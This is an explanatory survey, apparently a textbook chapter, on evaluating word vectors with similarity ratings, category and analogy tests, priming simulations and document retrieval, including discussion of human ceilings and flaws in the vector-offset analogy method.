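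Raters for MEN, a 2012 collection of 3,000 word pairs, saw two pairs at a time and picked the one whose words were more related. Each pair was compared with 50 others, and its score is the number of times raters picked it. This avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, but it rules out the usual calculation of agreement between raters. As a substitute, two of MEN's creators each rated the whole collection, and their ratings had a correlation of .68.

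Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999* to distinguish similar words from words that are merely associated. They took 900 pairs from the roughly 72,000 collected in a free-association experiment, in which people read a word and write down the first related word that comes to mind. They made another 99 by pairing words at random. The dataset contains 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, ranging from concrete to abstract.

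Hill and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 119 pairs by moving sliders from 0 to 6, and the published averages are on a ten-point scale. The instructions gave "cup" and "mug" as synonyms, "alligator" and "crocodile" as very similar, and "car" and "tyre" as related but not similar. Everyone's set included the same 20 pairs, which revealed that 32 people generally rated too high or too low. Hill and colleagues shifted those people's ratings by a point. They also dropped 99 people, mostly for disagreeing with the rest, which may have raised the dataset's reported agreement of .67.

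| Dataset | Pairs | Raters | Question | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubenstein and Goodenough | 65 | 51 | similarity | .85 (see below) |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 13 or 16 per pair | mixed wording, in effect relatedness | .61 |
| MEN | 3,000 | 50 comparisons per pair | relatedness | .68 (two creators) |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | at least 36 per pair | similarity only | .67 |

### Similar words and associated words

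Hill and colleagues distinguish similarity from association, although the two usually coincide. "Car" and "bike" are similar because both have wheels and are means of transport, while "car" and "petrol" are different kinds of thing but are associated because one needs the other and people often mention them together. In a set of free-association pairs, Hill and colleagues found a correlation of .65 between strength of association and closeness in WordNet. A model that captured only association could therefore do well on a carelessly chosen set of pairs. To detect such a model, a dataset needs pairs such as "refrigerator" and "food", which are strongly associated but not similar.

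The effect of the instructions is clearest in word pairs that people have rated under both kinds of instructions. The first two rows below come from the Cambridge Computer Laboratory's page on SimLex-999, and the rest from Szumlanski and colleagues, who had students rate the relatedness of 30 of Rubenstein and Goodenough's pairs.

| Pair | Similarity | Relatedness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| coast, shore | 9.00 | 9.10 | 0–10 |
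| clothes, closet | 1.96 | 8.00 | 0–10 |
| car, automobile | 3.92 | 4.00 | 0–4 |
| journey, car | 1.16 | 3.00 | 0–4 |
| food, rooster | 0.89 | 2.59 | 0–4 |

Synonyms get high ratings whichever question people answer, but the ratings of associated pairs change a lot with the question. The two sets of ratings for the 30 pairs still correlate at .91, which makes the difference look minor. The correlation is this high largely because the pairs fall into two separate groups, with fourteen rated 2.82 or more for similarity and the other sixteen rated 1.68 or less. Any sensible ratings will separate the two groups and so produce a high correlation. Among the lower sixteen pairs alone, the published averages correlate at only about .57.

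Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex instructions, and the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. An earlier study had sorted the pairs by hand into a similarity group and an association group, with unrelated pairs in both. The new ratings had a correlation of .73 with the old ones in the similarity group and .38 in the association group, so the original raters had mostly been judging association. According to one sentence in the paper, the ratings fell further in the similarity group, but this is probably a slip, because the conclusion drawn from it requires the opposite.

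The first objection in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) is that these tasks confuse similarity with relatedness. WordSim-353 rates "cup" and "coffee" as more similar than "car" and "train", so a model that correctly ranks them the other way is penalised. The paper describes two remedies: splitting WordSim-353 into similar pairs and related pairs, and collecting new ratings, as SimLex does. Splitting the dataset is the weaker remedy because the similar pairs keep their old ratings and the only low-rated pairs beside them are unrelated, so a model of pure association would still score well.

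Neither remedy determines whether a model should capture similarity or association. Faruqui and colleagues leave that question open, and it probably has no general answer. Hill and colleagues suggest that similarity matters more for compiling a thesaurus or translating, and association for sorting texts by topic. Some vectors are not meant to capture either. A network that learns its vectors while labelling parts of speech may well put "cat" next to "man", because both are nouns. It is safest to choose the dataset that fits the purpose before seeing any scores, because afterwards one can always find a reason to prefer the dataset on which the model did best.

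### What happened when models met SimLex-999

Hill and colleagues tested an LSA space, a space of weighted word counts, and three sets of vectors from neural networks, including word2vec, which learns vectors by predicting nearby words. All the neural vectors did better on WordSim-353 and MEN than on SimLex-999, where scores across the models ranged from .098 to .414. The vectors that did worst on SimLex-999 had a published score of .713 on WordSim-353, although Hill and colleagues got a notably lower figure when they tested the downloaded vectors. These vectors also did poorly on MEN, which tests association, so capturing association instead of similarity can't fully explain their low SimLex-999 score.

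A more direct test used the 333 most strongly associated pairs in SimLex-999, whose similarity ratings still run from 0.23 ("shrink" and "grow") to 9.80 ("vanish" and "disappear"). All three sets of neural vectors scored lower on these pairs than on the full dataset. Hill and colleagues conclude that association interferes with the models' estimates of similarity. That is plausible, but some of the drop probably comes from leaving out the full dataset's 99 random pairs, which are easy because both their ratings and their cosines should be low.

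Opposites add to the difficulty. SimLex raters gave "smart" and "dumb" 0.60 and "leave" and "enter" 1.38, whereas WordSim-353 raters were told to treat such pairs as similar. LSA gives opposites cosines about as high as those of synonyms. In *PAP900*, a set of Portuguese emotion words rated for both similarity and relatedness, the pairs that raters found related but dissimilar were also often opposites, such as "contente" (happy) and "triste" (sad). A low score on SimLex-999 may thus reflect trouble with opposites as well as with pairs like "clothes" and "closet", so the two kinds of pair are worth checking separately.

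Sahlgren's comparison of neighbours for "knife" suggests that narrow context windows should favour similarity, but Hill and colleagues found little support for this overall. Narrowing the window from ten words to two made almost no difference to word2vec, and LSA did slightly better with the wide window, though narrow windows did help with verbs and adjectives. It helped more to train on grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object, instead of words that are merely nearby. The gain was especially large on the strongly associated pairs.

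Scores rose quickly after that. By 2016 the Cambridge page listed .56 for the best model trained on ordinary text in one language and .76 for a hybrid that also used two lexical databases. The hybrid's score is much weaker evidence about whether text alone can yield similarity of meaning, because people compile lexical databases partly to record which words are similar.

### The human ceiling

A score of .414 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Researchers usually compare it with the agreement among the raters, called the human ceiling, which they calculate in two ways. One method correlates each rater's scores with every other rater's and averages the results, giving .61 for WordSim-353 and .67 for SimLex-999. The other correlates each rater's scores with the average of all the others, giving .76 and .78. The second is the fairer comparison, because the model's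 score is also a correlation with an average. The choice of ceiling can determine whether a model appears to outperform people. For example, the published score of .713 on WordSim-353 is well above the first ceiling but below the second.

Neither figure is really a ceiling. Each person's ratings contain quirks and slips that partly cancel out in the average, so a model can predict the average better than any one person does. Suppose the raters are equally reliable, their errors are independent and the average correlation between two of them is r. Then the reliability of the average of k raters, meaning its expected correlation with the average from another k people like them, is

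reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

*Self-report measures of subjective time*, a comparison of questionnaires, provides a check on this formula. Its 19 raters judged similarity of meaning, and the average correlation between two raters was only .39. The formula predicts a reliability of .92 for their averaged ratings, and the study measured the same value by another method. The highest correlation we can expect between a model and these averaged ratings is the square root of their reliability, or .96. For WordSim-353, with 13 raters and r = .61, the same calculation gives about .98, well above the so-called ceiling.

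According to Zesch and Gurevych, the human agreement figure of .85 for Rubenstein and Goodenough's 65 pairs measures how well 15 people agreed with their own earlier ratings when they rated 36 of the pairs a second time. Hill and colleagues report that a model had passed this figure by 2011, with .86. The original experiment has no figure for agreement between raters. The nearest substitute is Philip Resnik's 1995 figure of .90 for how well a single rater agrees with the average, obtained from ten graduate students and researchers who rated 30 of the pairs. By that standard, the model's .86 was still below human agreement.

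Later methods did. ACL's *RG-65 Test Collection (State of the art)* lists a score of .92 for a method based on Wiktionary, the collaborative online dictionary. This means that the method predicts the average opinion on these 65 pairs better than a typical person would. It doesn't mean that the method knows the words better than people do, since someone who disagrees with the average hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything. The pairs are also fairly easy, because many are either near-synonyms or have nothing to do with each other. (Hill and colleagues say that none of the dissimilar pairs are associated, but the students who gave "journey" and "car" a relatedness of 3.00 out of 4 would disagree.)

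Human agreement also varies with the word pairs and the question raters are asked, so a ceiling from one dataset can't be used for another. Zesch and Gurevych automatically extracted pairs from German job descriptions, scientific abstracts and slides, and their 21 raters had an overall correlation of .48, with .56 for adjective pairs and .28 for verb pairs. People seem to agree less about relatedness than about similarity. In the study by Szumlanski and colleagues, individual students' ratings of relatedness had an average correlation of .77 with the group's, compared with .90 for similarity in Resnik's study, but the pairs and the people were different. *PAP900* allows a cleaner comparison because it has both kinds of rating for the same dataset, and agreement was again lower for relatedness (.68) than for similarity (.76).

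### Word senses, tuning and frequency

The other objections that Faruqui and colleagues raise about the ratings would remain even if everyone agreed on what similarity means. (They also object that scores on ratings are a poor guide to practical use, and *Bio-SimVerb and Bio-SimLex* cites a study in which SimLex-999 was the only dataset without a negative correlation.)

Many words have several senses, but most datasets ask for one rating per pair. In WordSim-353, "bank" and "money" get 8.5 out of 10, so the raters were clearly thinking of the financial kind of bank. A model whose corpus contained more about rivers would score lower even if it represented that corpus accurately. The proposed remedy is to show raters each word in a sentence and give the model a separate vector for each sense. Hill and colleagues left sentences out of SimLex-999, arguing that the second word usually makes the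 sense clear, as "money" does for "bank", and that listing a word's senses is itself subjective. This explains why people agree on such pairs, but a model with only one vector for "bank" still mixes all the word's uses.

Zesch and Gurevych tried another solution, listing each sense as a separate item with a short explanation. This made no significant difference to how well their raters agreed, but it lets a researcher check whether a model can tell the senses apart.

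Tuning is a problem because most of these datasets come as a single list, with no part set aside for adjusting the model. If researchers each make their own split, their results are no longer comparable, and the parts may be too small to give stable scores, since the ten datasets that Faruqui and colleagues list average 781 pairs. Researchers can instead tune on one dataset and report results on the others, or choose the settings that do best on average across many tasks. MEN has a standard split, which ACL's *MEN Test Collection (State of the art)* gives as 2,000 pairs for development and 1,000 for testing. SimLex-999 has no standard split, and Hill and colleagues chose 200 dimensions for word2vec after finding that this worked best on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 itself.

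The last objection concerns the cosine. In many spaces, words that are about equally common end up close together whatever they mean. Faruqui and colleagues cite a study from 2015 that ranked words from the most to the least frequent and found that

average rank of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours ≈ 1000 × (the word's own rank)^0.17.

The neighbours of the 100th most common word have an average frequency rank of about 2,200, and those of the 10,000th most common word about 4,800. If meaning alone decided which words were close, we would not expect such a regular link with frequency. Because of this link, two common words may get a higher cosine than their meanings justify. Newer datasets include both common and rare words, which reveals the problem but does not fix it. Some researchers have proposed adjusting the distances so that a few words are no longer close to almost everything, but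 as of 2016 nobody had established whether this helps with similarity ratings. In the meantime, a researcher can look at the pairs that a model places too close together and check whether the words in each pair tend to be equally common.

### Language models as raters

Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun collecting them from language models instead. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, examined this for several kinds of word rating, including similarity. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* followed up earlier evidence that GPT-4's ratings are closer to published human averages than one person's are. Beating one person is a modest achievement, as the calculation above shows, so the study collected new human ratings to find the "number needed to beat", the number of people whose ratings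 must be averaged to match the model. One of its four datasets covers the relatedness of ambiguous words in context, which single ratings for isolated pairs can't capture.

How closely a model's ratings match people's depends heavily on the property being rated. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, four models' ratings correlated with human ratings at above .82 for how concrete a word is, but below .45 for how emotionally arousing it is.

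Those figures are for single words. *The Multidimensional Nature of Semantic Transparency in a Cross‐Linguistic Perspective* comes closer to a test of word pairs, because it measures how much each part of a Chinese compound contributes to the meaning of the whole. Cosines from ready-made Tencent vectors had correlations of .63 and .64 with human ratings for the first and second parts, compared with .45 and .55 for GPT-4's ratings. For the compound as a whole, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of .67, compared with .59 for the best vector measure. So a language model's rating may not always be a better substitute for human judgement than a cosine.

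Even if a language model's ratings agreed more closely with people's, they would not be a fully external answer key, because the model learns mostly from text. If it rates opposites as too similar, that fault will raise the score of a vector space that shares it. WordSim-353 has been online since 2002, so a model may also have read the published ratings during training. Its agreement with them would then come partly from memory. Some recent work instead tests language models against human ratings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) scores representations from language models against the human ratings in SimLex-999, and *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* asks the models to rate pairs of words and compares their answers with people's.

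## Testing with categories, analogies and reaction times

Synonym items and similarity ratings test a space on pairs of words. Other tests examine how the space arranges whole groups of words, or whether it consistently represents a relation, such as that between a country and its capital. Psychologists also compare spaces with behaviour that reflects what people know about meaning without asking them to judge it, such as how quickly they recognise a word.

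### Categories and their centres

The category test that Bullinaria and Levy used has 530 words, ten from each of 53 categories. The categories come from norms that Battig and Montague published in 1969, which record the words people gave as members of each category. The program averages the vectors of a category's words to find its centre, then measures the distance from each word to all 53 centres. The score is the percentage of words that are closest to their own category's centre. Guessing would score about 2%.

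Anyone who runs this test should leave a word out when computing its own category's centre, because otherwise a space that holds no information about categories could score 100%. This would happen if all 530 vectors had the same length and were at right angles to one another. Each word would have a cosine of 0 with the other 52 centres but 1/√10, or .32, with its own, only because its own vector is part of that average.

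Clustering is a harder version of the same idea, because the program doesn't know the categories. A common set has 60 concrete nouns, five from each of 12 categories such as insects, tools and vegetables. A clustering algorithm sorts them into 12 groups using only the distances between vectors, and the researcher then compares the groups with the categories. The usual score is purity:

purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ,

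where N is the number of nouns and nₖⱼ is the number of nouns from category j in group k. In other words, each group gets credit for its most common category. Suppose that ten groups match ten categories perfectly, one contains all five insects and three of the animals, and the last contains the other two animals. Purity is then (50 + 5 + 2)/60, or 95%.

The purity expected by chance is much higher than one in twelve. If we deal the nouns at random into twelve groups of five, more than half of the groups will contain at least two nouns from the same category, and the average purity is about 32%. The score also depends on the clustering algorithm, so two spaces are comparable only if the researcher clustered both the same way.

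### One related word against ten random ones

Bullinaria and Levy's distance comparison test uses 200 pairs of related words, such as "lettuce" and "cabbage" or "competence" and "ability". For each target word, the program compares the distance to its partner with the distances to ten control words drawn at random from the other pairs. This resembles a synonym question with eleven choices, but the scoring is more lenient. The score is the percentage of control words that are further from the target than its partner, so chance is 50%.

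A space can therefore score 95% even if the partner is the nearest word for only half of the 200 targets. That score means 100 failures in 2,000 comparisons, and each failure could involve a different target.

Both the category test and the distance comparison test the large-scale structure of a space. To pass the distance comparison, the program needs to put "lettuce" nearer to "cabbage" than to words like "brother". To pass the category test, it needs to put "lettuce" nearer to other vegetables than to metals. One TOEFL item, by contrast, has the stem "enormously" and the alternatives "appropriately", "uniquely", "tremendously" and "decidedly". All four are adverbs that could fit many of the same sentences, so the program has to make a much finer distinction. The distance comparison can't test such distinctions, and it even counts opposites such as "black" and "white" as related pairs.

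The coarser tests are more practical because their words are common enough to have decent vectors in most corpora. When Bullinaria and Levy built a space from 168 million words of internet newsgroup messages, too many of the TOEFL words were rare for the synonym test to be reliable, but they could still run the other two. But an easy test soon stops separating good spaces from better ones. With about 90 million words of the British National Corpus, scores on the distance comparison were already close to the maximum, while scores on the category and synonym tests were still rising with corpus size.

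A category test can only show that a space contains the distinctions in its answer key. Bullinaria and Levy ran the same procedure with 100 words from each of twelve parts of speech, and the best vectors again scored close to the maximum. A space can do well on both tests because "hammer" can be near the other tools and still be nearer to the average noun than to the average verb. But a high score for parts of speech is evidence about grammar and would be weak support for a claim about meaning.

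### Analogies by vector arithmetic

An analogy item has the form a : b :: c : ?, as in man : woman :: king : ?. The answer keys come from grammar and facts about the world, so they don't require ratings. The standard set, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013, has 19,544 questions covering 14 relations. Some relations are grammatical, like the one between "banana" and "bananas", and others are factual, like the one between "Athens" and "Greece".

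The program answers by the vector-offset method. It subtracts the vector of a from that of b to get the offset between them, then adds this to c:

d ≈ b − a + c.

The sum almost never falls exactly on a word, so the program returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the sum. The score is the percentage of questions for which the returned word is exactly the expected answer. Since any word in the vocabulary could be the answer, random guessing would score practically zero. The test is supposed to show whether a relation corresponds to a consistent direction in the space.

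In an example with invented three-number vectors, the offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1, 3), and adding it to "king" gives (5, 1, 3).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with (5, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 0, 0) | .85 |
| queen | (5, 3, 0) | .81 |
| woman | (1, 3, 3) | .66 |
| man | (1, 2, 0) | .53 |

The nearest word is "king", one of the three input words. Programs return "queen" only because they exclude the input words from the candidate answers. Real vectors can behave the same way. A blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center (2019) reports that king − man + woman is closest to "king", with "queen" second, and calls this "quite disappointing".

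### How much the excluded words matter

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often the analogy method returns one of its input words. With word2vec vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia, and with the input words allowed as answers, the method returned c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%, so at most about 2% of the answers were right. With the input words excluded, the same vectors scored 60%.

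The size of the drop depends on the vectors. In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019), accuracy fell from 74% to 21% with ready-made vectors trained on Google News. The 2025 review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* still lists the return of an input word among the method's known problems.

The reason lies in the geometry, which Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, work out. Suppose c and the correct answer d both have length 1, and write o for the offset b − a. The sum c + o is closer to d than to c only if

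o · (d − c) > 1 − c · d.

The left side measures how well the two offsets agree, and the right side is the cosine distance between c and d. Fournier and colleagues find that the two offsets usually have similar lengths. If the lengths are exactly equal, the cosine between the offsets must exceed .5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between offsets is about .3 for inflections such as "student" and "students", and lower for other kinds of relation. These averages fall below .5, which helps explain why the sum usually ends up nearest to the word it started from.

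Linzen concedes that any sensible person would also rule out the input words when answering an analogy question. But that person would be using knowledge of how such questions work, whereas the test is meant to provide evidence about the geometry of the space. Some results can also come from the exclusion itself. In a well-known demonstration of gender bias in word vectors, he : doctor :: she : ? gives "nurse". According to Nissim and colleagues, the program could not have answered "doctor" because it was an input word, and it does answer "doctor" once the exclusion is lifted. They accept that word vectors contain human biases but doubt that this is a good way to show it.

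The rule also sometimes makes a correct answer impossible. For snow : white :: sugar : ?, the answer is "white", which the program has to exclude.

### Answering without the offset

When the input words are excluded as answers, a program may be able to find d without any arithmetic, by returning the nearest neighbour of c. Linzen tested this as a baseline. It scored 70% on plurals, because a singular noun's nearest neighbour is often its plural, as with "banana" and "bananas". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which moves in the wrong direction, still got 45% of the plurals right.

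Across all 14 relations, though, the offset method did much better than the baseline. Linzen compared three spaces that differed only in the number of context words on either side:

| Context window | Offset method | Nearest neighbour of c | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | .53 | .11 | .42 |
| 5 words | .60 | .24 | .36 |
| 10 words | .58 | .25 | .33 |

The offset does contribute something. The space that would rank last on accuracy alone beats the baseline by the largest margin, so it has the best evidence of consistent offsets.

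Linzen's other check was to reverse the questions. If the offset from "Athens" to "Greece" matches the offset from other capitals to their countries, it should work equally well in reverse. Accuracy fell by .11 on average, and for well-known capitals it fell from .90 to .53. For American cities and states it fell from .69 to .17, which is easier to excuse, since a state has many cities and the offsets can't all be the same. Changes in accuracy correlated at .72 with changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which suggests that much of the difference came from which words happened to be neighbours.

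*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reached a similar conclusion with a larger test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. With GloVe, another popular set of ready-made vectors, accuracy was highest when c and d were close together. Accuracy was about 59% for inflections, 26% for encyclopedic facts and 8% for words formed with prefixes and suffixes. (The paper prints these as fractions of one per cent, but they are evidently proportions.) "Happiness" is further from "happy" than "students" is from "student", so the method is less likely to find it.

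They also fixed c as "marry" and d, the correct answer, as "remarry", and varied the example across ten pairs such as "tell" and "retell". Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The others produced "marrying", "marries", "eloped", "betrothed" or "fiancée". Since the offset from "marry" to "remarry" never changed, the offsets of the example pairs must have differed, even though the prefix "re-" means much the same thing in all of them.

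Rogers and colleagues also doubt that many questions about meaning have one right answer. If a trout goes with a river, a lion could reasonably go with "den", "savanna" or "zoo". The analogy questions in the SAT, the American college admission test, offered a list of answers to choose from, but the vector version does not.

### A better test of the same claim

Fournier and colleagues accept that the standard test is flawed, but argue that its flaws don't show that the regularities are absent. A more direct approach is to measure whether the offsets of related pairs are parallel. This needs a comparison, because offsets can be roughly parallel even when the pairs are mismatched. If country names occupy one region of the space and capitals another, all the lines from countries to capitals will run in similar directions, even those from France to Beijing and from China to Paris.

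Their solution, the pairing consistency score, has three steps. First, compute the cosine between every two offsets for a relation. Next, shuffle the second words so that the pairs are wrong, and compute the cosines again. The score is the probability that a cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A space that separates countries from capitals but doesn't match them up would score .5. For the Google News vectors and BATS, the results were:

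| Relations | Example | Standard accuracy | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, mismatched categories | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | student, students | .69 | .295 | .147 | .851 |
| Prefixes and suffixes | home, homeless | .16 | .156 | .120 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic facts | Athens, Greece | .20 | .198 | .260 | .559 |
| Dictionary relations | sofa, couch | .06 | .031 | .093 | .539 |

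The mismatched categories are nonsense relations that combine the first words of one relation with the second words of another. For encyclopedic facts, the nonsense offsets are more parallel than the true ones, so parallel offsets alone are very weak evidence of a real relation. Pairing consistency is above .5 throughout, which supports the claim that the vectors contain some regular relations. But it is high only for inflections, and barely better than chance for the two groups most related to meaning.

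The choice of test can also change which vectors look best. Of six sets of vectors, Numberbatch, which combines text with a hand-made network of general knowledge, had the highest pairing consistency for inflections (.924) but the second-lowest accuracy on the standard test (.36). A researcher interested in offsets should therefore report pairing consistency. Anyone who still uses the standard test should also report the nearest-neighbour baseline, with separate scores for each relation, because one list of capitals supplies 23% of the questions in the Google set and the gender relation supplies less than 3%.

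A low overall score may also be weak evidence about how well the vectors capture meaning. In the 2013 paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig that introduced the offset method, LSA vectors answered at most 16.5% of the grammatical analogies correctly, compared with up to 39.6% for vectors from a neural language model trained on the same news text. LSA counts words by passage and ignores their order, so it has little information about grammar. It could fail most of these questions and still be good at identifying words about the same subject.

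### Word associations and word sorting

Word association norms record the proportion of people who gave each response to a cue word in a free-association experiment, such as the one that supplied most of the pairs in SimLex-999. To test a space, a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary by cosine with the cue word and note the position of the most common response, or correlate the cosines with the proportions.

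These norms measure association rather than similarity, so a space that puts "bread" next to "butter" should do well. But some responses only complete familiar phrases, and a word near the cue may be a sensible associate that few people mentioned. Associations can also be stronger in one direction than the other, which cosine can't capture because it is the same in both directions.

Sorting tasks let people decide which relations between words matter. In 1970 Jeremy Anglin asked adults and children in the third and fourth grades to sort 20 words by meaning into as many piles as they liked. The words included nouns such as "boy", "girl", "horse" and "flower", as well as verbs, adjectives and prepositions. The similarity of two words is the proportion of people who put them in the same pile. The 20 words form 190 pairs, whose similarities can be compared with the cosines between their vectors.

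Landauer and colleagues describe a simulation with five LSA spaces, built from samples of what American students read at levels from third grade to college. The third-grade space had a correlation of .50 with the children's sorting and .35 with the adults'. For the college space, the figures were .61 and .50. More text made the space more like both groups, but it remained closer to the children. (The samples grew in size as well as difficulty, so the comparison can't separate the two.)

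Anglin found that adults sorted words by abstract categories more than children did. In LSA's college space, the average cosine was .23 for two words of the same part of speech and .17 for two words of different parts of speech, a much weaker separation than people made. Landauer and colleagues attribute this to LSA's use of large passages and its lack of word order, which would also make grammatical analogies difficult for it.

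They also report correlations of .90 with both groups, but only after averaging the pairs at each level of abstraction. Averaging removes most of the noise, so this figure shows that the broad pattern is right. The correlations over all 190 pairs better indicate how well the space predicts a particular pair.

### Priming

In a priming experiment, people see a word or passage and then a string of letters, and press a key to show whether the string is a real word. They respond faster if the word is related to what they just saw. The difference in reaction time is the standard for scoring a word-vector space, which passes if the words that people respond to faster have higher cosines with the context than the other words.

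Landauer and Dumais used LSA to simulate an experiment that Till, Mross and Kintsch had published in 1988. The experiment used 27 pairs of short passages, and both passages in a pair ended in the same ambiguous word. In one pair, the word was "mint". In the first passage, townspeople are amazed that the mint is the only building left standing. In the second, a guest thinks about how much garlic was in the meal and asks for a mint.

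After a varying delay, people saw one of several target words. "Money" and "candy" are related to the two senses of "mint". "Earthquake" and "breath" are related to what a reader would infer from one of the passages, but not to "mint" itself. An unrelated word, such as "ground", provided a baseline.

When the target followed within 100 milliseconds, people responded faster to both "money" and "candy" than to the baseline word, whichever passage they had read. At 300 milliseconds, they responded faster only to the word that fitted the passage. At one second, they also responded faster to the inferred word.

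LSA does not model time, so Landauer and Dumais matched each delay with a different cosine. They used the ambiguous word alone for the shortest delay, the passage up to the ambiguous word for the second, and the entire passage for the third. They represented the text in the last two cases by the average of its word vectors. The table gives the average cosines over all 27 pairs, with words from the garlic passage to illustrate each target's role.

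| Delay | Context | Related or fitting target | Other target | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 ms | "mint" alone | money .21, candy .20 | – | ground .07 |
| 300 ms | the passage before "mint" | candy .21 | money .15 | – |
| 1 second | the whole passage | breath .21 | earthquake .14 | ground .15 |

The vectors show the same pattern as the reaction times. The ambiguous word is about equally close to both of its associates, and the passage is closer to the associate that fits. The wrong inference is no closer to the passage than an unrelated word. Landauer and colleagues report that all the differences corresponding to those in the experiment were significant at p < .001, with effects about as large as in the human data.

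The paired passages make this a strong design. "Breath" fits the garlic passage and "earthquake" fits the other, so every target is the right word once and the wrong word once. Word length and frequency therefore can't explain the advantage of the fitting words, though they could affect the comparison with the unrelated word. Cosines are comparable only within a row, since the average vector of a passage tends to be moderately close to everything, and the cosine for the unrelated word rises from .07 to .15.

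LSA accounts less well for the timing, because it doesn't predict that the ambiguous word should count alone at first and the whole passage a second later. Landauer and colleagues admit that fitting the timing requires assuming that people take about a second to combine the words into a single vector. The simulation therefore supports the distances in the space, but not an account of how reading unfolds. It also predicts only the averages for groups of targets that people had already chosen for being related or unrelated, so a space could pass without predicting which of two related words speeds up responses more.

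Predicting individual reaction times takes many more word pairs and some statistical controls. People recognise short and common words faster, and cosines in many spaces also vary with word frequency, so the two could be correlated even if the space contained nothing about meaning. The usual remedy is to predict the reaction times from the length and frequency of both words first, then add the cosine and see how much the prediction improves:

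gain = R²(controls and cosine) − R²(controls alone),

where R² is the proportion of the variance in reaction times that the prediction explains. If the controls explain 30% and adding the cosine raises this to 32%, the gain is two percentage points. A gain of that size may still matter, because individual reaction times are full of noise that no measure of meaning could predict. It helps to estimate how much of the variance is predictable at all, for instance by checking how well the average times of half the participants predict those of the other half.

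The table below compares the tasks.

| Task | Property of the space it tests | Typical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Category centres | Whether members of a category lie in the same region | Including a word in its own centre inflates the score; fine distinctions don't matter |
| Clustering purity | Whether the categories emerge without labels | High chance level; depends on the clustering algorithm |
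| Distance comparison | Whether related words are closer than random ones | Lenient scoring; good spaces all score near the maximum |
| Analogies by vector offset | Whether a relation has a consistent direction | Excluding the input words and returning near neighbours can produce right answers |
| Pairing consistency | Whether true pairs have more parallel offsets than shuffled ones | Needs many pairs for each relation; scores for semantic relations are close to chance |
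| Association norms | Whether words that people link are close together | Set phrases; sensible associates that few people mention |
| Word sorting | Whether the space groups words as people do | Few words; people choose their own criteria |
| Priming | Whether closeness predicts faster responses | Noisy reaction times; effects of frequency and length |

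## Testing the vectors of whole passages

In the priming simulation, the average of a passage's word vectors represented the passage. Most tests of whole passages use some version of this method, usually with weights:

p = Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ vᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the vector of word i, nᵢ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and wᵢ is its weight, which is higher for words that are more informative about the topic. Dividing p by the number of words turns the sum into an average without changing any cosine.

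A sum of word vectors ignores word order, as the columns of LSA's table do, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" again get the same vector. Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997) give a more elaborate pair in *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?* In one sentence, an office worker with a drinking problem hits the bottle, and in the other, an office manager who has been drinking hits a sales worker with a bottle. They call the two sentences identical for LSA, but strictly this requires a stop list, a list of very common words that the program ignores, because the sentences contain different numbers of "the", "a" and "was". Both sentences contain "not", which only adds a vector to the sum and doesn't reverse any meaning.

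A test can expose this weakness only if its correct answers depend on word order or negation. The usual passage tests differ a good deal in how much their answers depend on either.

### Finding documents

In a retrieval test, experts judge which documents in a collection are relevant to each query. The program ranks the documents by the cosine between their vectors and the query's. The usual score is average precision. Precision at a given rank is the proportion of documents up to that rank that are relevant, and average precision is the mean of the precisions at the ranks of the relevant documents. If a query has three relevant documents, at ranks 1, 3 and 6, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or .72.

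In their introduction to LSA, Landauer and colleagues report that it improved retrieval by 16% over the same method without dimension reduction. The figure comes from a large trial organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Dumais, in *Latent Semantic Indexing (LSI) and TREC-2*, described in 1994. (LSI is the name for LSA in retrieval.) The collection had 742,331 usable documents, too many for the factorisation at the time. Dumais built a space of 199 dimensions from a sample of about 70,000 and placed the others in it by adding up their word vectors. The trial produced three comparisons:

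| Queries | Documents ranked | Without reduction | LSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions, about 51 different words | all | .3018 | .2505 | −17% |
| Full descriptions | 38,175 with judgements | .3700 | .3789 | +2% |
| Summaries, about 11 different words | 38,175 with judgements | .2589 | .3008 | +16% |

The 16% is the best of three results. LSA helps most with short queries, because a long query already contains many of the words that relevant documents use.

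The first row is unfair to LSA because a labelling error spoiled the run that Dumais submitted, so the judges never saw some of the documents that the corrected run ranked highly. Of the 5,000 documents in the corrected run's top-100 lists, 927 were never judged, so they counted as irrelevant. If 31 of those were relevant, LSA would have found as many relevant documents in its lists as the other method. The same problem can affect any new method tested on an old collection, and it lowers scores most for methods that find documents no other method found.

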